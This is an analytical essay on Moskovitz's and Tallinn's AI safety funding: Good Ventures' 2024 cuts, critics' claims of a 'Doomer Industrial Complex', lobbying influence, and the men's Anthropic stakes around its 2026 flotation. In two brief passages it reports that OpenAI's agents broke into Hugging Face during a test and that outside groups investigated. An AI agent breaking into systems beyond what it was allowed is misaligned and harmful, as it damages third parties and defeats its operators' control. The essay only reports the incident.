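### What they stopped funding in 2024

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It was not closing any whole programme. It said that rapid expansion had stretched its leaders too thin, and stressed that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made the decision.

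The announcement did not list the areas. On the Effective Altruism Forum, people who knew some of the affected grantees pieced together a partial list that included wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, gene editing and digital minds. Researchers who work on digital minds study whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally. Good Ventures had also stopped supporting parts of the rationalist community. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, said Open Philanthropy could no longer make grants to his organisation.

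Losing even a small share of the couple's giving can matter a lot to grantees. Forbes India reports that the couple gave more than $600 million in fiscal 2025. Five per cent of $600 million is $30 million, about as much as Tallinn's fund distributed in its 2025 round. In an answer to the forum question *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, a grantee said the think tank Rethink Priorities had relied on Good Ventures for much of its work over the previous 18 months. Another foundation took over funding for its insect work through 2026, but other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding.

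For digital minds, the change was mostly a decision by Good Ventures not to start funding a new area. Berger said his staff had wanted to explore it but that the foundation did not plan to fund it.

### Moskovitz's reasons

Moskovitz spent hours answering critics on the forum. He mainly argued that money no longer limited his giving. He wrote that he and his colleagues had come to treat their capital as nearly infinite and had assumed that everything else was too. But every new area also used up attention and political influence, and exposed him to more stress and arguments. The couple's political work that year already made him anxious about retribution.

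Reputation was a large part of this. Moskovitz wrote that some of the work harmed the effective altruism "brand" as well as the couple. He gave the example of digital minds research, which might make people think that worries about AI depend on machines becoming conscious, as in the Terminator films, when an AI could cause a catastrophe without being conscious. He later withdrew this passage because he felt readers had misunderstood it. He said he cared about digital minds and hoped another donor would fund the research, and that "PR risk" was too narrow a description of his concerns.

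One reader suggested that Moskovitz endow an independent grant-maker, so that he could truthfully say he didn't make the decisions. Moskovitz had once proposed this himself, and his team had told him it was naive. As an example, he said many people in San Francisco disliked him because they thought he supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney he hadn't voted for. His only connection to Boudin was a 2019 grant to a group that later supported him, and a public statement explaining this barely helped.

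Moskovitz felt answerable for every grant but could not know all the grantees, and he wrote that he did not sufficiently trust Open Philanthropy's judgement. Tallinn, by contrast, uses the S-process, which lets a single enthusiastic recommender direct his money.

Moskovitz objected to the rationalists' habit of "decoupling", which means judging an idea separately from the person who holds it and from its unpleasant associations. He thought this led them to tolerate people with fringe opinions as long as those people were right about something unpopular. "I don't want to be responsible for that community anymore," he wrote, even if supporting it seemed to do good on balance.

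### What the grantees objected to

Habryka was the most persistent critic. He argued that Moskovitz had blacklisted a community, and that the talk of limited time and energy disguised this. Lightcone clearly worked on AI safety, he argued, so a funder who only wanted to focus on AI safety would have judged it by its results. Moskovitz partly conceded the point. He said he had first tried to remove individual problems, but couldn't predict which grants would go wrong when he made them, so he resorted to "broad strokes".

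On digital minds, Habryka thought that people trying to control AI systems should ask whether those systems matter morally, and that the answer could affect technical choices about how to control them. He also doubted that avoiding odd subjects would protect anyone's reputation. Another commenter pointed out that nearly all of the previous year's bad press was about areas Good Ventures still funded, such as existential risk from AI. Moskovitz agreed that the attacks would continue, but thought that doing fewer things would attract fewer of them.

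The commenter's observation seriously weakens the reputational argument, because the couple kept the work that drew the most hostility and dropped research that few journalists had noticed. The cuts are easier to defend as a choice about what Moskovitz was willing to answer for. He would take abuse for AI safety, which he believed in, but not for insect welfare, about which he remained unconvinced after years of thinking.

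Habryka also claimed that strange ideas had attracted much of the field's other money, including Tallinn's and Buterin's. Open Philanthropy had supported places where people could discuss such ideas freely, and he expected talented people to drift away without those places. Moskovitz doubted that those donors would otherwise have stayed out. He thought a different approach might have built a much larger coalition, and that the movement was becoming less appealing to other funders. Neither man offered much evidence. Tallinn's history fits both accounts, since he came to AI safety through Yudkowsky's writing but did so years before Open Philanthropy existed.

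Habryka and Moskovitz agreed that the field depended too much on one couple. Habryka complained that Open Philanthropy had discouraged him from working on Tallinn's fund and on Lightspeed Grants, a project meant to help more donors give. Moskovitz said that he regretted the lost time and accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for it. When FTX's money arrived, he had felt that more donors would follow. After FTX collapsed, he wrote, "'Tomorrow, there will be more of us' doesn't feel true anymore."

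### Distance from the effective altruism label

Tuna told Forbes India that she prefers to "emphasise the ideas over the label". Moskovitz once said that people debate whether he is "core" to the effective altruism movement. In the 2024 argument, he said he could not control the community's norms and did not have to pay for them.

The couple have stepped back from effective altruism's name much further than from its ideas or people. Open Philanthropy's official reasons for becoming Coefficient Giving don't mention effective altruism, and its old name didn't either. But in 2024 it had a programme called Effective Altruism, which supported career advice and fundraising for effective charities. It now does that kind of work through its Effective Giving & Careers Fund, and is nearly tripling the funding available there in 2026. It still chooses causes by their importance, their neglect by others,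 and the chance of making progress.

Moskovitz and Tuna narrowed their giving in 2024 because the backlash affected which work they were prepared to defend. They kept supporting AI safety, and their total giving to it rose to several times its earlier level. Some of the narrowing has since ended. On 1 October 2025, Berger announced that Good Ventures was again open to funding work on digital minds and would consider, case by case, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and some research on humanity's long-term future.

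In 2026 Moskovitz was among the first donors to Lightcone Commons, a fund announced by his fiercest critic, Habryka, and also supported by Tallinn. The fund lets several donors share the cost and the responsibility, which Moskovitz had said he wanted.

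## How did Moskovitz answer his critics in the industry?

In 2024 Moskovitz hoped that funding fewer subjects would bring fewer attacks, but the attacks grew. In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that Americans had not come to distrust AI on their own. According to *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a network of effective altruists with $1 billion from donors such as Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried.

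Moskovitz had answered much of this a month earlier, in a long interview recorded on 10 October with Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery and is "fairly critical of EA". *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety* is probably his fullest public defence. After Sacks's post, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy replied in Fortune. Coefficient Giving declined to comment when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) asked the following April.

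### How the accusation grew

Investors were slow to criticize Moskovitz. When Andreessen attacked the field's rich donors in June 2023, he named only Bankman-Fried. That October, the finance blog Naked Capitalism discussed Open Philanthropy's grants in Washington in *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023).

At the start of 2024, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, wrote in Techdirt's *2023* that effective altruist organisations had put half a billion dollars into an "AI Existential Risk" ecosystem since 2014. In a later article, Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, she argued that the movement's leaders had always cared most about AI and had used global poverty to attract recruits. She found some embarrassing quotations, including one from 2013 in which Yudkowsky wrote that the rest of effective altruism mattered only because it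 got more people involved in "the actual plot".

This account doesn't fit Moskovitz, though it may be fair about what Yudkowsky wanted. Moskovitz told Thompson that when he first met effective altruists, he thought their fears about AI were "sci-fi". If the movement used poverty to recruit people to AI safety, its biggest funder was very slow to change focus, since AI safety made up only about 12% of Open Philanthropy's giving up to 2024.

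Sacks had been complaining about an "AI Existential Risk Industrial Complex" on his podcast, All-In, so often that a critic on the forum LessWrong, in *In Which I Make the Mistake of Fully Covering an Episode*, wondered whether there was any point in answering him again. Weiss-Blatt's number had doubled by the time Sacks shortened the phrase.

### What the $1 billion counts

Weiss-Blatt calculated her half-billion figure from the organisations' websites and two public lists of donations. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, and the rest came from Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, FTX's Future Fund, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools gifts from many donors. She left out grants for more immediate concerns such as jobs, privacy and disinformation.

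The total in a second summary was $883 million. In an undated X post saved in a public collection of links called *Test Information Space*, Weiss-Blatt pointed out that both totals omitted $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Including that money brought both totals above $1 billion.

| | First summary | Second summary |
|---|---|---|
| Grants counted | $500 million | $883 million |
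| FLI's money | $665 million | $665 million |
| Sum | $1,165 million | $1,548 million |
| FLI's share of the sum | 57% | 43% |

Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders* identifies the $665 million as Buterin's 2021 gift of cryptocurrency. So about half of the money in Sacks's plot came from one gift by a man whom Sacks, according to Fortune, did not single out. Weiss-Blatt had also written in Techdirt that Musk supplied nearly 90% of FLI's funds, which can't be true of any period that includes Buterin's gift.

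Weiss-Blatt said in Fortune that Open Philanthropy was "by far" the largest donor. That seems inconsistent with the commonly cited figure of $336 million for its AI safety grants, which is about half of the $665 million Buterin gave FLI, though the $336 million figure is probably too low. The $665 million is also the amount FLI received, not the amount it spent on persuasion.

Both totals also mix technical research with advocacy, and nobody outside the organisations could fully separate the two. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* records a grant of $5.16 million to a group that does "technical research and field-building". Eleven months later, Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety Exit Grant October 2023* records another $1.87 million for the group, whose description by then includes advocacy. Both grants were for general support, so the group could spend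 them on experiments or on open letters. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), which is critical of existential-risk arguments, describes the whole $336 million as money for research, while Sacks calls this kind of funding "propaganda money". In Coefficient Giving's own figures for 2025, which leave out policy work, a little under half went to technical research.

The number is already out of date, because Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety in 2026. Critics now cite a much larger one. *The $43 Billion Machine*, by the advocacy group Bull Moose Project, describes a network that threatens Republican candidates and American AI policy. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, quoting the New York Post, breaks that sum into $5.9 billion donors have spent and $37.8 billion they have pledged.

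About 86% of the "machine" is money that nobody has given yet, and much of it depends on Anthropic's founders selling their shares and keeping a promise to give away 80% of their wealth. The $5.9 billion figure is also strange. Moskovitz and Tuna had given a little over $4 billion to all causes by late 2025, so it must include a lot of spending on problems like malaria.

### Did the donors manufacture the distrust?

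Sacks's evidence was a poll in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. He attributed the difference to the donors' money. But the two countries have different newspapers and politics and very different recent economic histories, any of which could affect how people answer a poll about AI. The comparison would support his claim only if Americans were also much warier of AI than people in other rich democracies where these donors spend little. He would still have to show that the distrust followed the grants.

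People's specific worries are better evidence. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a newsletter on effective altruism, told Fortune that most people fear cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the dangers the billionaires talk about. If donors spent $1 billion to make Americans afraid of godlike machines, and Americans worry about cheating on homework instead, the donors wasted their money.

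Weiss-Blatt seems to agree with part of this. In an issue of her newsletter listed on Reletter's *AI PANIC* page, she writes that years of "human extinction" narratives "failed to resonate with the public". She thinks campaigners are changing their message for that reason, and perhaps the new one will work better. But a message that failed to resonate can't have produced the distrust Sacks complained about.

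Moskovitz told Thompson that Open Philanthropy had been "more measured" in its rhetoric than other effective altruists. The grant records give him some support. The Center for AI Safety organised the 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and Weiss-Blatt says that Open Philanthropy supplied over 90% of the center's funds. Yet Open Philanthropy's grant that October was an "exit grant", meant to cover about one more year. Open Philanthropy may have had other reasons for ending its support, but the timing would be odd if it was funding a publicity campaign.

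Luke Muehlhauser, who works on the foundation's AI grants, played down publicity as well. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, he credited most concrete progress to dozens of people working behind the scenes for years. His examples of progress included government AI safety institutes, the draft code of practice for the European Union's AI Act, and export controls on chips.

Some donors do pay for messaging. Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, reports that FLI gave the Center for Humane Technology $500,000, partly for "messaging cohesion" among people worried about existential risk. The centre's co-founder, Tristan Harris, later featured prominently in a cinema documentary about AI. Viewers could fairly want to know about this funding, although it came from FLI, not Moskovitz. But in December 2025, Weiss-Blatt described the protest group Stop AI as a loose band of volunteers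 without such backing, and its members were alarmed enough to get arrested.

The grants have surely made the extinction argument more visible, because they pay the salaries of many of the experts whom journalists call. But Sacks offered no good evidence for his claim that the money created the public's distrust.

### Would regulation favour Anthropic?

The charge of regulatory capture is more serious, because Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic and, at the time of the interview, an observer on its board. Weiss-Blatt says that effective altruists lobby for strict licensing, restrictions on open-source models, and civil and criminal liability for developers. A large laboratory could easily afford a licence that costs a few million dollars, but a small one might go out of business. A part-owner of a large laboratory could therefore profit from a licensing law even if he supported it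 in good faith.

Moskovitz answered that there had been almost no regulation to profit from. He told Thompson that most of what his side had tried had "just gotten nowhere", and when asked about complaints of a patchwork of regulations, he replied, "Can we have one first?" This was slightly unfair, since the European Union had adopted its AI Act the year before, and California's governor had signed SB 53, a safety law for frontier developers, less than two weeks before the interview. But SB 53 places its heaviest duties on the largest developers, including Anthropic, so it would be a poor way to protect the company from start-ups.

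Moskovitz also said he didn't think any of the laboratories had much of a technical "moat", meaning an advantage that rivals can't easily copy, except perhaps in coding agents. This remark helps his case less, because a company without such an advantage has more reason to want legal protection from competitors. He called the tension between funding safety and backing companies that build dangerous capabilities "super real", and said he had not resolved it. He later moved his Anthropic stake into a non-profit.

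Critics outside the industry also think that talk of existential risk serves AI companies, but for a different reason. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares these companies to the cigarette makers of the 1950s, who called for more research to delay regulation. He thinks AI companies achieve the same delay by flooding the debate with potential future risks. Sacks, however, thinks the same talk will strangle the industry. Kayser-Bril's argument applies to companies that warn of extinction while resisting rules about present harms, but less well to a donor who complains that there are too few rules of any kind.

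### Is he against technology?

Moskovitz could answer this charge easily. He had invested in the AI company Vicarious by 2012, built AI features into Asana, and pays several times the price of a subscription to use Anthropic's coding tool without limits. He pointed out that he had not signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause, and called the people who want one "a particular subgroup". In its reply to Sacks, Open Philanthropy said that technology had greatly improved human life and that AI could speed up science and economic growth, but that leaders across the political spectrum also saw unprecedented risks.

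His main argument was that going somewhat slower is the quickest way to get there. He expects "something pretty bad" to happen with AI, after which frightened customers and governments will hold everybody back, including Asana and the AI labs. It especially worried him that the most impressive demonstrations tend to have the fewest controls on what the AI can access, because leaving out controls is the easiest way to make a good demonstration. In July 2026, nine months after he said this, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, which is at least the kind of accident he had in mind.

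Moskovitz's business argument for going slowly works only if an accident would be bad enough to frighten people but small enough to recover from. It gives no reason to go slowly if accidents do little damage, as has been true of most software, and it greatly understates the danger if the first big one kills everybody. Moskovitz takes that worst case seriously. When Thompson asked whether one AI would end up dominating the others, he said "if we survive". He may have chosen the business argument because it suits an audience of technology executives.

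He also described changing his mind. In the days of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, he thought such systems couldn't do mathematics and would never scale. He wrote down testable assumptions, which turned out to be wrong. This partly answers Andreessen's question about what observation would prove the worriers wrong, because it shows that Moskovitz tests his beliefs about what AI can do. But he did not tell Thompson what would convince him that a very capable AI was safe.

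Thompson made a better objection than Sacks did. He thought the Biden administration had taken safety advocates too seriously and had damaged relations with China by restricting chip exports, a measure it could use only once. If powerful AI is 10 or 20 years away, China will have had time to build its own chips. Moskovitz said his side was "certainly" involved in the export controls and called this a legitimate disagreement. He thinks powerful AI may come soon, in which case a few years' lead matters a great deal. Neither man is against technology, and they disagree about when powerful AI will arrive. Thompson granted that he might be wrong about the timing, and Moskovitz said he didn't know what would happen.

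### Influence that nobody voted for

The critics' strongest objection is to how much influence one donor has. Naked Capitalism's extracts describe two grants, totaling $15.5 million, that Open Philanthropy made in the spring of 2023 to RAND, a think tank that advises the American government. The money was for work on AI and biosecurity, and RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend it at his discretion. That September Matheny joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors. He was therefore spending Moskovitz's money on AI policy research while helping to oversee a company in which Moskovitz had invested, which is a bad arrangement even if nobody did anything improper.

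Congress had a similar problem. According to Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, staff funded by Open Philanthropy worked in all three Senate offices that then-Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had asked to investigate AI. One interviewee called the money behind such posts "overwhelmingly lopsided". Horizon, a fellowship organisation that Open Philanthropy helped start, said it did not screen applicants for their views on long-term AI risks or send them to particular offices. But its director did not answer when a reporter asked how much of its funding still came from Open Philanthropy. Bull Moose Project now also lists fellows in the State Department, the Department of War and other agencies.

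Critics make the same complaint about journalism. The Tarbell fellowship pays reporters' salaries and places them in newsrooms for up to two years. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a very hostile newsletter article, names Bloomberg, TIME and The Guardian among the hosts and traces a significant part of the money to Open Philanthropy. A reader of a story about AI risk would want to know that a donor with strong views on the subject had helped pay the reporter, although a fellowship doesn't prove the story is slanted.

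Open Philanthropy published pages for individual grants, and a footnote in its *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* listed every grant it had made partly for the sake of AI policy. But this disclosure only helps people who already know where to look. A voter who writes to a senator about AI has no reason to check who pays the aide, and Coefficient Giving has since taken down its central database. Muehlhauser's point about quiet work is a good answer to people who accuse the foundation of running a publicity campaign, but it rather confirms the fears of those who think the foundation has too much private influence.

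Thompson said that by giving effective altruism millions, Moskovitz was enabling "the whole lot of them". Moskovitz replied that the movement is not one organisation with one programme. He compared the charge to accusing somebody of giving money to Antifa, and said that he and his colleagues pay particular organisations to do particular things. This is true, and it rebuts the idea that the movement has a secret headquarters. But a few dozen organisations can disagree and still all depend on the same donor. Moskovitz himself had said on the Effective Altruism Forum that he wanted a more diverse group of funders.

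His role has grown since then. He told Thompson that he used to disagree with Open Philanthropy's programme officers but didn't have time to argue the point, which was part of why he stepped down as Asana's chief executive. A donor who knows the subject and argues with his staff probably makes better grants, but he also has more personal say over policy.

The people making the accusation have interests of their own. At the end of November 2025, the New York Times reported that Sacks still had investments in areas where he was setting policy. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley Ghouls Melt Down Over Report on David Sacks Business Conflicts* noted that his friends' defence of him didn't address this. Sacks was also unelected, and as a White House adviser he had far more direct power over AI policy than any fellow in a Senate office. He is therefore poorly placed to make the accusation, but a voter could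 reasonably object to both his influence and Moskovitz's.

The problem will probably get worse as the grants get bigger. OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Coefficient Giving funds one of them, Redwood Research. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* also reports that Coefficient Giving's Alexander Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if OpenAI and Anthropic list their shares. Groups that investigate AI companies may then depend on money that rises and falls with those companies' share prices.

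### Did anyone change their mind?

There is no sign that Moskovitz's defence persuaded any of his critics. In December 2025 Weiss-Blatt was still naming him and Tallinn as the billionaires behind a well-funded ecosystem, and her attack on the AI documentary the following April was as fierce as anything she had written. By then Sacks had left his White House post and started his own political fund, and he was still blaming the "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of AI. *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026), a July essay in Pirate Wires, described effective altruism as an ideology that treats loving your own daughter more than a stranger as a defect.

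Press coverage has changed, but the critics deserve more of the credit than Moskovitz does. Weiss-Blatt complained in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* that reporters rarely mentioned Moskovitz, Tallinn or Bankman-Fried as the movement's biggest funders. Fortune, The Philadelphia Inquirer and The Next Web have since reported where Moskovitz's money goes. Fortune also printed Open Philanthropy's reply and mocked Sacks's theory in its headline, though its reporter may well have found the theory silly without Moskovitz's influence.

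## Can an investor in an AI company be a credible supporter of AI safety?

Much of the suspicion about Tallinn and Moskovitz comes from their shares in Anthropic. Both men invested in 2021, when the company had no product and no revenue. On 19 November 2026 it floated on the stock market at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Moskovitz had given his shares to a non-profit by then, but Tallinn still has his.

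### The 2021 investment

Accounts differ on who approached whom. According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, Tallinn heard during the pandemic that Dario Amodei was leaving OpenAI to start a company, and contacted him immediately. Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026) says that Amodei was looking for investors in early 2021 and turned to Tallinn, among others. Both accounts could be true, since the two had known each other for about ten years and probably spoke more than once.

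Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million Series A, its first large round of outside funding. NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* reports that the round valued the company at around $461 million, while CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo* gives $623 million. The round's investors therefore bought roughly 20% to 27% of Anthropic together. In 2022 Tallinn invested again, in a $580 million round led by Sam Bankman-Fried. Ámbito's *De alertar sobre los peligros de la IA a amasar una fortuna* reports that he invested $60 million across the two rounds, which is about 8.5% of the total raised.

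Moskovitz also invested in the Series A. NDTV Profit says he did so through Open Philanthropy, but this is probably a mistake. He and Cari Tuna later gave the shares away, which they couldn't have done if Open Philanthropy had owned them.

Moskovitz says that he and Tuna invested "to promote safety, not racing". He said this in November 2026, five years after the investment, when the company's success was already embarrassing him, so it is weaker evidence than something written at the time. Tallinn's case has some independent support, because people familiar with the investment told CNBC that he did not expect it to be profitable. He told Semafor in April 2023 that he wanted "to displace money that doesn't care". He also admitted that he had been of two minds. He said it was great to have a laboratory focused on safety, but "this is proliferation", because another competitor might speed everybody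 up.

### The displacement argument

Tallinn's case for investing, as he and his colleagues have described it over the years, has four premises:

1. Anthropic would have raised the money anyway.
2. The investor whose place he took would have cared less about safety.
3. An investor who cares can influence what the company does.
4. The profits will pay for safety work.

The argument depends mostly on premise 1. If it is true, Tallinn's money did not make Anthropic any bigger, so even a little influence or a few good grants would make the investment worthwhile. Otherwise, he helped create a new competitor in a race he considers deadly, and the influence and grants have to make up for that.

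### Would Anthropic have raised the money anyway?

Before investing, Tallinn asked Amodei to seek offers from venture capital funds, Ámbito reports, because he wanted to take another investor's place rather than add money that would accelerate AI. This was a sensible precaution that few investors take.

The displacement argument only works if the other offers are large enough, though. If a company wants $124 million, other investors would provide $100 million, and Tallinn puts in $40 million, then $16 million of his money displaces theirs and $24 million is extra. If the others had offered the full $124 million, all of his money would have displaced theirs, and if they had offered only $60 million, none of it would have.

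Ámbito does not say what offers Amodei found. But Newcomer, a newsletter about venture capital, reports that venture firms declined to invest in Anthropic for years because they feared that its unusual structure and preoccupation with safety made it a bad investment. This is awkward for Tallinn, because the investors who didn't care about safety were the ones staying away, so he may have displaced little of their money. He also led the round, and since other investors often wait for somebody to lead, he may have brought in money besides his own.

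Anthropic could probably have filled its 2022 round without Tallinn, because Bankman-Fried had plenty of money at the time and could have covered Tallinn's part as well. Tallinn's investment in that round may therefore have changed little. His earlier investment came when Anthropic most needed money, and it probably helped the company get started.

Tallinn's strategy would have another problem even if the venture funds had made generous offers, because an investor who loses his place in one company can buy shares in another. If he buys into a more reckless AI laboratory, Tallinn has only moved a careless investor's money to a worse place. In 2021 the money would more likely have gone into ordinary software, because investors were not yet excited about AI. The same strategy would be much harder to defend today.

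### Would somebody else have cared less?

Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried also invested early. If Anthropic's interest in safety put off ordinary investors, Tallinn's most likely replacement was another rich man who worried about AI, so having Tallinn as an investor gained very little. Bankman-Fried's case also shows that someone can say all the right things about existential risk and still be a terrible shareholder.

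Displacement could only work for a while, because training large models soon cost far more than a few worried donors could pay. Google had invested $300 million in Anthropic by April 2023, and *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) lists Google and Amazon among the investors the IPO has enriched. Anyone with a brokerage account can now buy shares in Anthropic, whatever they think about safety.

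Anthropic did more than Tallinn to keep such investors from taking control. Newcomer reports that no venture firm owns more than 2% of the company, and that Anthropic told investors it wanted to keep them below that level so that none would have outsized control. But later funding rounds have also shrunk Tallinn's share, which limits his own control.

### Did he influence the company?

Tallinn argued for putting Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser on the board instead of taking a seat himself. He thought Muehlhauser would represent his worries well. He told the Estonian business newspaper Äripäev, as quoted by CzechCrunch, that he invests in AI companies simply so that he can be there and talk to people.

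In *Anthropic's Elevator Problem*, Weinberg recalls Tallinn repeating, on a 2026 podcast, a friend's remark that a group small enough to fit in an elevator will decide the world's future. If this is right, being able to call Amodei could matter more than any number of shareholder votes. But Amodei had been taking Tallinn's calls since at least 2011, long before Tallinn could have invested in Anthropic.

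Tallinn had already tried this at DeepMind, a London AI laboratory. He was an early investor and board member, and came to own about 1% of the company. Google bought DeepMind for $650 million in 2014, and Tallinn's shares could not give him a say in what Google did next.

FLI's pause letter in March 2023 was the best public test of Tallinn's influence at Anthropic. Anthropic did not sign it, and co-founder Jack Clark said the company had a policy of not signing petitions. "Plan A failed," Tallinn told Semafor the next month. He complained of a "dissonance" between being privately concerned and publicly avoiding any step that would address the problem.

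Tallinn still thought Anthropic was the most safety-conscious of the laboratories. It had held back its chatbot, Claude, to deal with safety concerns, and had developed Constitutional AI, a way of constraining a model with written principles. Both count in the company's favour, but they do little to show that Tallinn influenced it. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over safety and might well have done the same things with different shareholders. None of the examples Tallinn gave Semafor was something Anthropic did because he asked.

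Tallinn may have achieved more in private conversations than outsiders can see, but he knows what was said in them, and he himself said that the plan had failed. By then he believed that even conscientious companies could no longer keep AI under control, and he wanted governments to cap the computing power used to train new models. He said of Anthropic's work, "I'm not sure if anyone should be" doing it. He still kept his shares, and the main remaining argument for holding them is the profits.

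### What the flotation was worth to him

Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its proposed range of $70 to $78, and began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It raised $81 billion, the most ever raised in a flotation. CzechCrunch puts the total at over $100 billion, but the New York Times reported a little more than $80 billion, so the lower figure is probably right. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, which was 17% above the offer price and made the company worth $1.75 trillion.

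Forbes estimates that Tallinn owns 1.15% of Anthropic. His holding was worth $15.6 billion at the offer price of $83, which implies about 188 million shares. The table applies that share count to the later prices, except in the first row, which uses the company's valuation in its last private round.

| Date | Price | Value of Tallinn's holding | Multiple of the $60 million he paid |
|---|---|---|---|
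| May 2026, private round | $965 billion for the whole company | $11.1 billion | 185 |
| Offer price | $83 a share | $15.6 billion | 260 |
| 19 November, opening | $111.50 a share | $21.0 billion | 350 |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 a share | $18.3 billion | 304 |

Between the opening and the close, Tallinn lost about $2.7 billion on paper, roughly 16 times his listed gifts to AI safety. On 24 November the shares traded below $83, so his holding was briefly worth less than at the offer price. He can do little about these swings for now. Ámbito reports that Anthropic has barred certain shareholders with more than 0.5% of the company from selling for up to a year, and CzechCrunch reports that a similar lock-up covers Tallinn's shares.

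All these values for Tallinn are estimates, because his exact stake is undisclosed. According to Mint, it depends on how far later funding rounds diluted it and on whether he has sold anything. Äripäev's *Anthropicu IPO kasvatas Jaan Tallinna vara üle 15 miljardi* (2026) notes that estimates of the stake differ by billions of euros. The seven founders' holdings, by contrast, appear in the company's filing with the American securities regulator. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reports that each has about 240 million shares, which at $83 a share comes to $19.9 billion.

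Even the Forbes figures appear inconsistent. At $83 a share the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, and 1.15% of that is $17.3 billion, not $15.6 billion. The $1.5 trillion is probably "fully diluted", meaning that it includes shares which staff and others have a right to receive but don't yet own. Forbes seems to have calculated the 1.15% from a smaller total.

### Will the profits pay for safety work?

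According to ERR News, Tallinn believes he can do the most good by investing in AI companies and giving the returns to non-profits that work on safety. This has become the strongest part of his case, because a tenth of his holding would be worth $1.56 billion at the offer price, about nine times everything he has given to AI safety so far.

It can hardly have been his main reason in 2021 if he really did not expect to make money. It may still be a good argument for keeping the shares now, but he is defending the original decision partly by citing a lucky outcome.

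He also hasn't given his new billions away yet, and CzechCrunch reports that he hasn't announced what he will do with them. Although the lock-up keeps him from selling his shares, he could easily make another pledge like the one that ended in 2024, tied to Anthropic's share price instead of the price of ether. Until he does, the fourth premise is a prediction about what he will choose to do.

Anthropic raised $81 billion in a single day, while Coefficient Giving expects to commit about $1 billion to AI safety in all of 2026. Anthropic will spend some of its money on safety too, and a dollar of independent research may be worth far more than a dollar of computing power. But if Tallinn's early investment helped speed up the AI race, his donations have to offset a great deal of spending.

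### Moskovitz's answer

A spokesman for Moskovitz and Tuna told the New York Times that they moved their Anthropic shares into a non-profit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling them. He declined to name the non-profit. *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces the article at length on LessWrong. Moskovitz has said that the shares are "entirely in our foundation", which sounds like Good Ventures. But that foundation's latest available tax filing groups private investments into general categories and does not name Anthropic, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Alexander Berger has said that the shares did not literally go to Coefficient Giving.

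The exact size of the stake is not publicly known. Forbes valued it at $500 million in November 2025 and later put it at no more than 0.8% of the company, which would be at most $7.7 billion at the May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. The jump is so large that Forbes probably changed its estimate of the stake as well as of the company. It is safe to say only that the shares are worth billions.

Moskovitz openly criticised Anthropic as it went public. "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing," he told the Times. It was the second laboratory he had supported that disappointed him. He had already fallen out with OpenAI's leaders as OpenAI became more of a business.

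The story that he also tried to get the flotation delayed should count as unconfirmed. In his statement, he asked the companies to slow down their work on AI, not to postpone a sale of shares, and the Times article as Jacobine reproduces it mentions no such attempt. The story may be a garbled version of his statement.

Moskovitz's answer is better than Tallinn's in one important respect, because he can't reverse it. He gave up the shares well before the flotation, and US law does not let a charity return assets to a donor who regrets his gift, whereas Tallinn can still change his mind about every dollar. But Moskovitz has been less open about who holds the shares. If the public doesn't know which non-profit has them, it can't tell how that non-profit votes at shareholders' meetings or when it sells.

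### Conflicts that remain

Giving the shares away removed Moskovitz's chance of a personal profit. He still has a reason to care about the share price, because a charity that owns billions of dollars of Anthropic stock can make larger grants when the stock rises.

In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass used this to make a much larger accusation in a post that drew nearly five million views. He claimed that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, that these support METR, the non-profit that evaluates Anthropic's models, and that METR's reviews are suspiciously favorable. Protos reported the claim without checking it. METR says it takes no money from AI laboratories, although they give it a lot of free access to their models.

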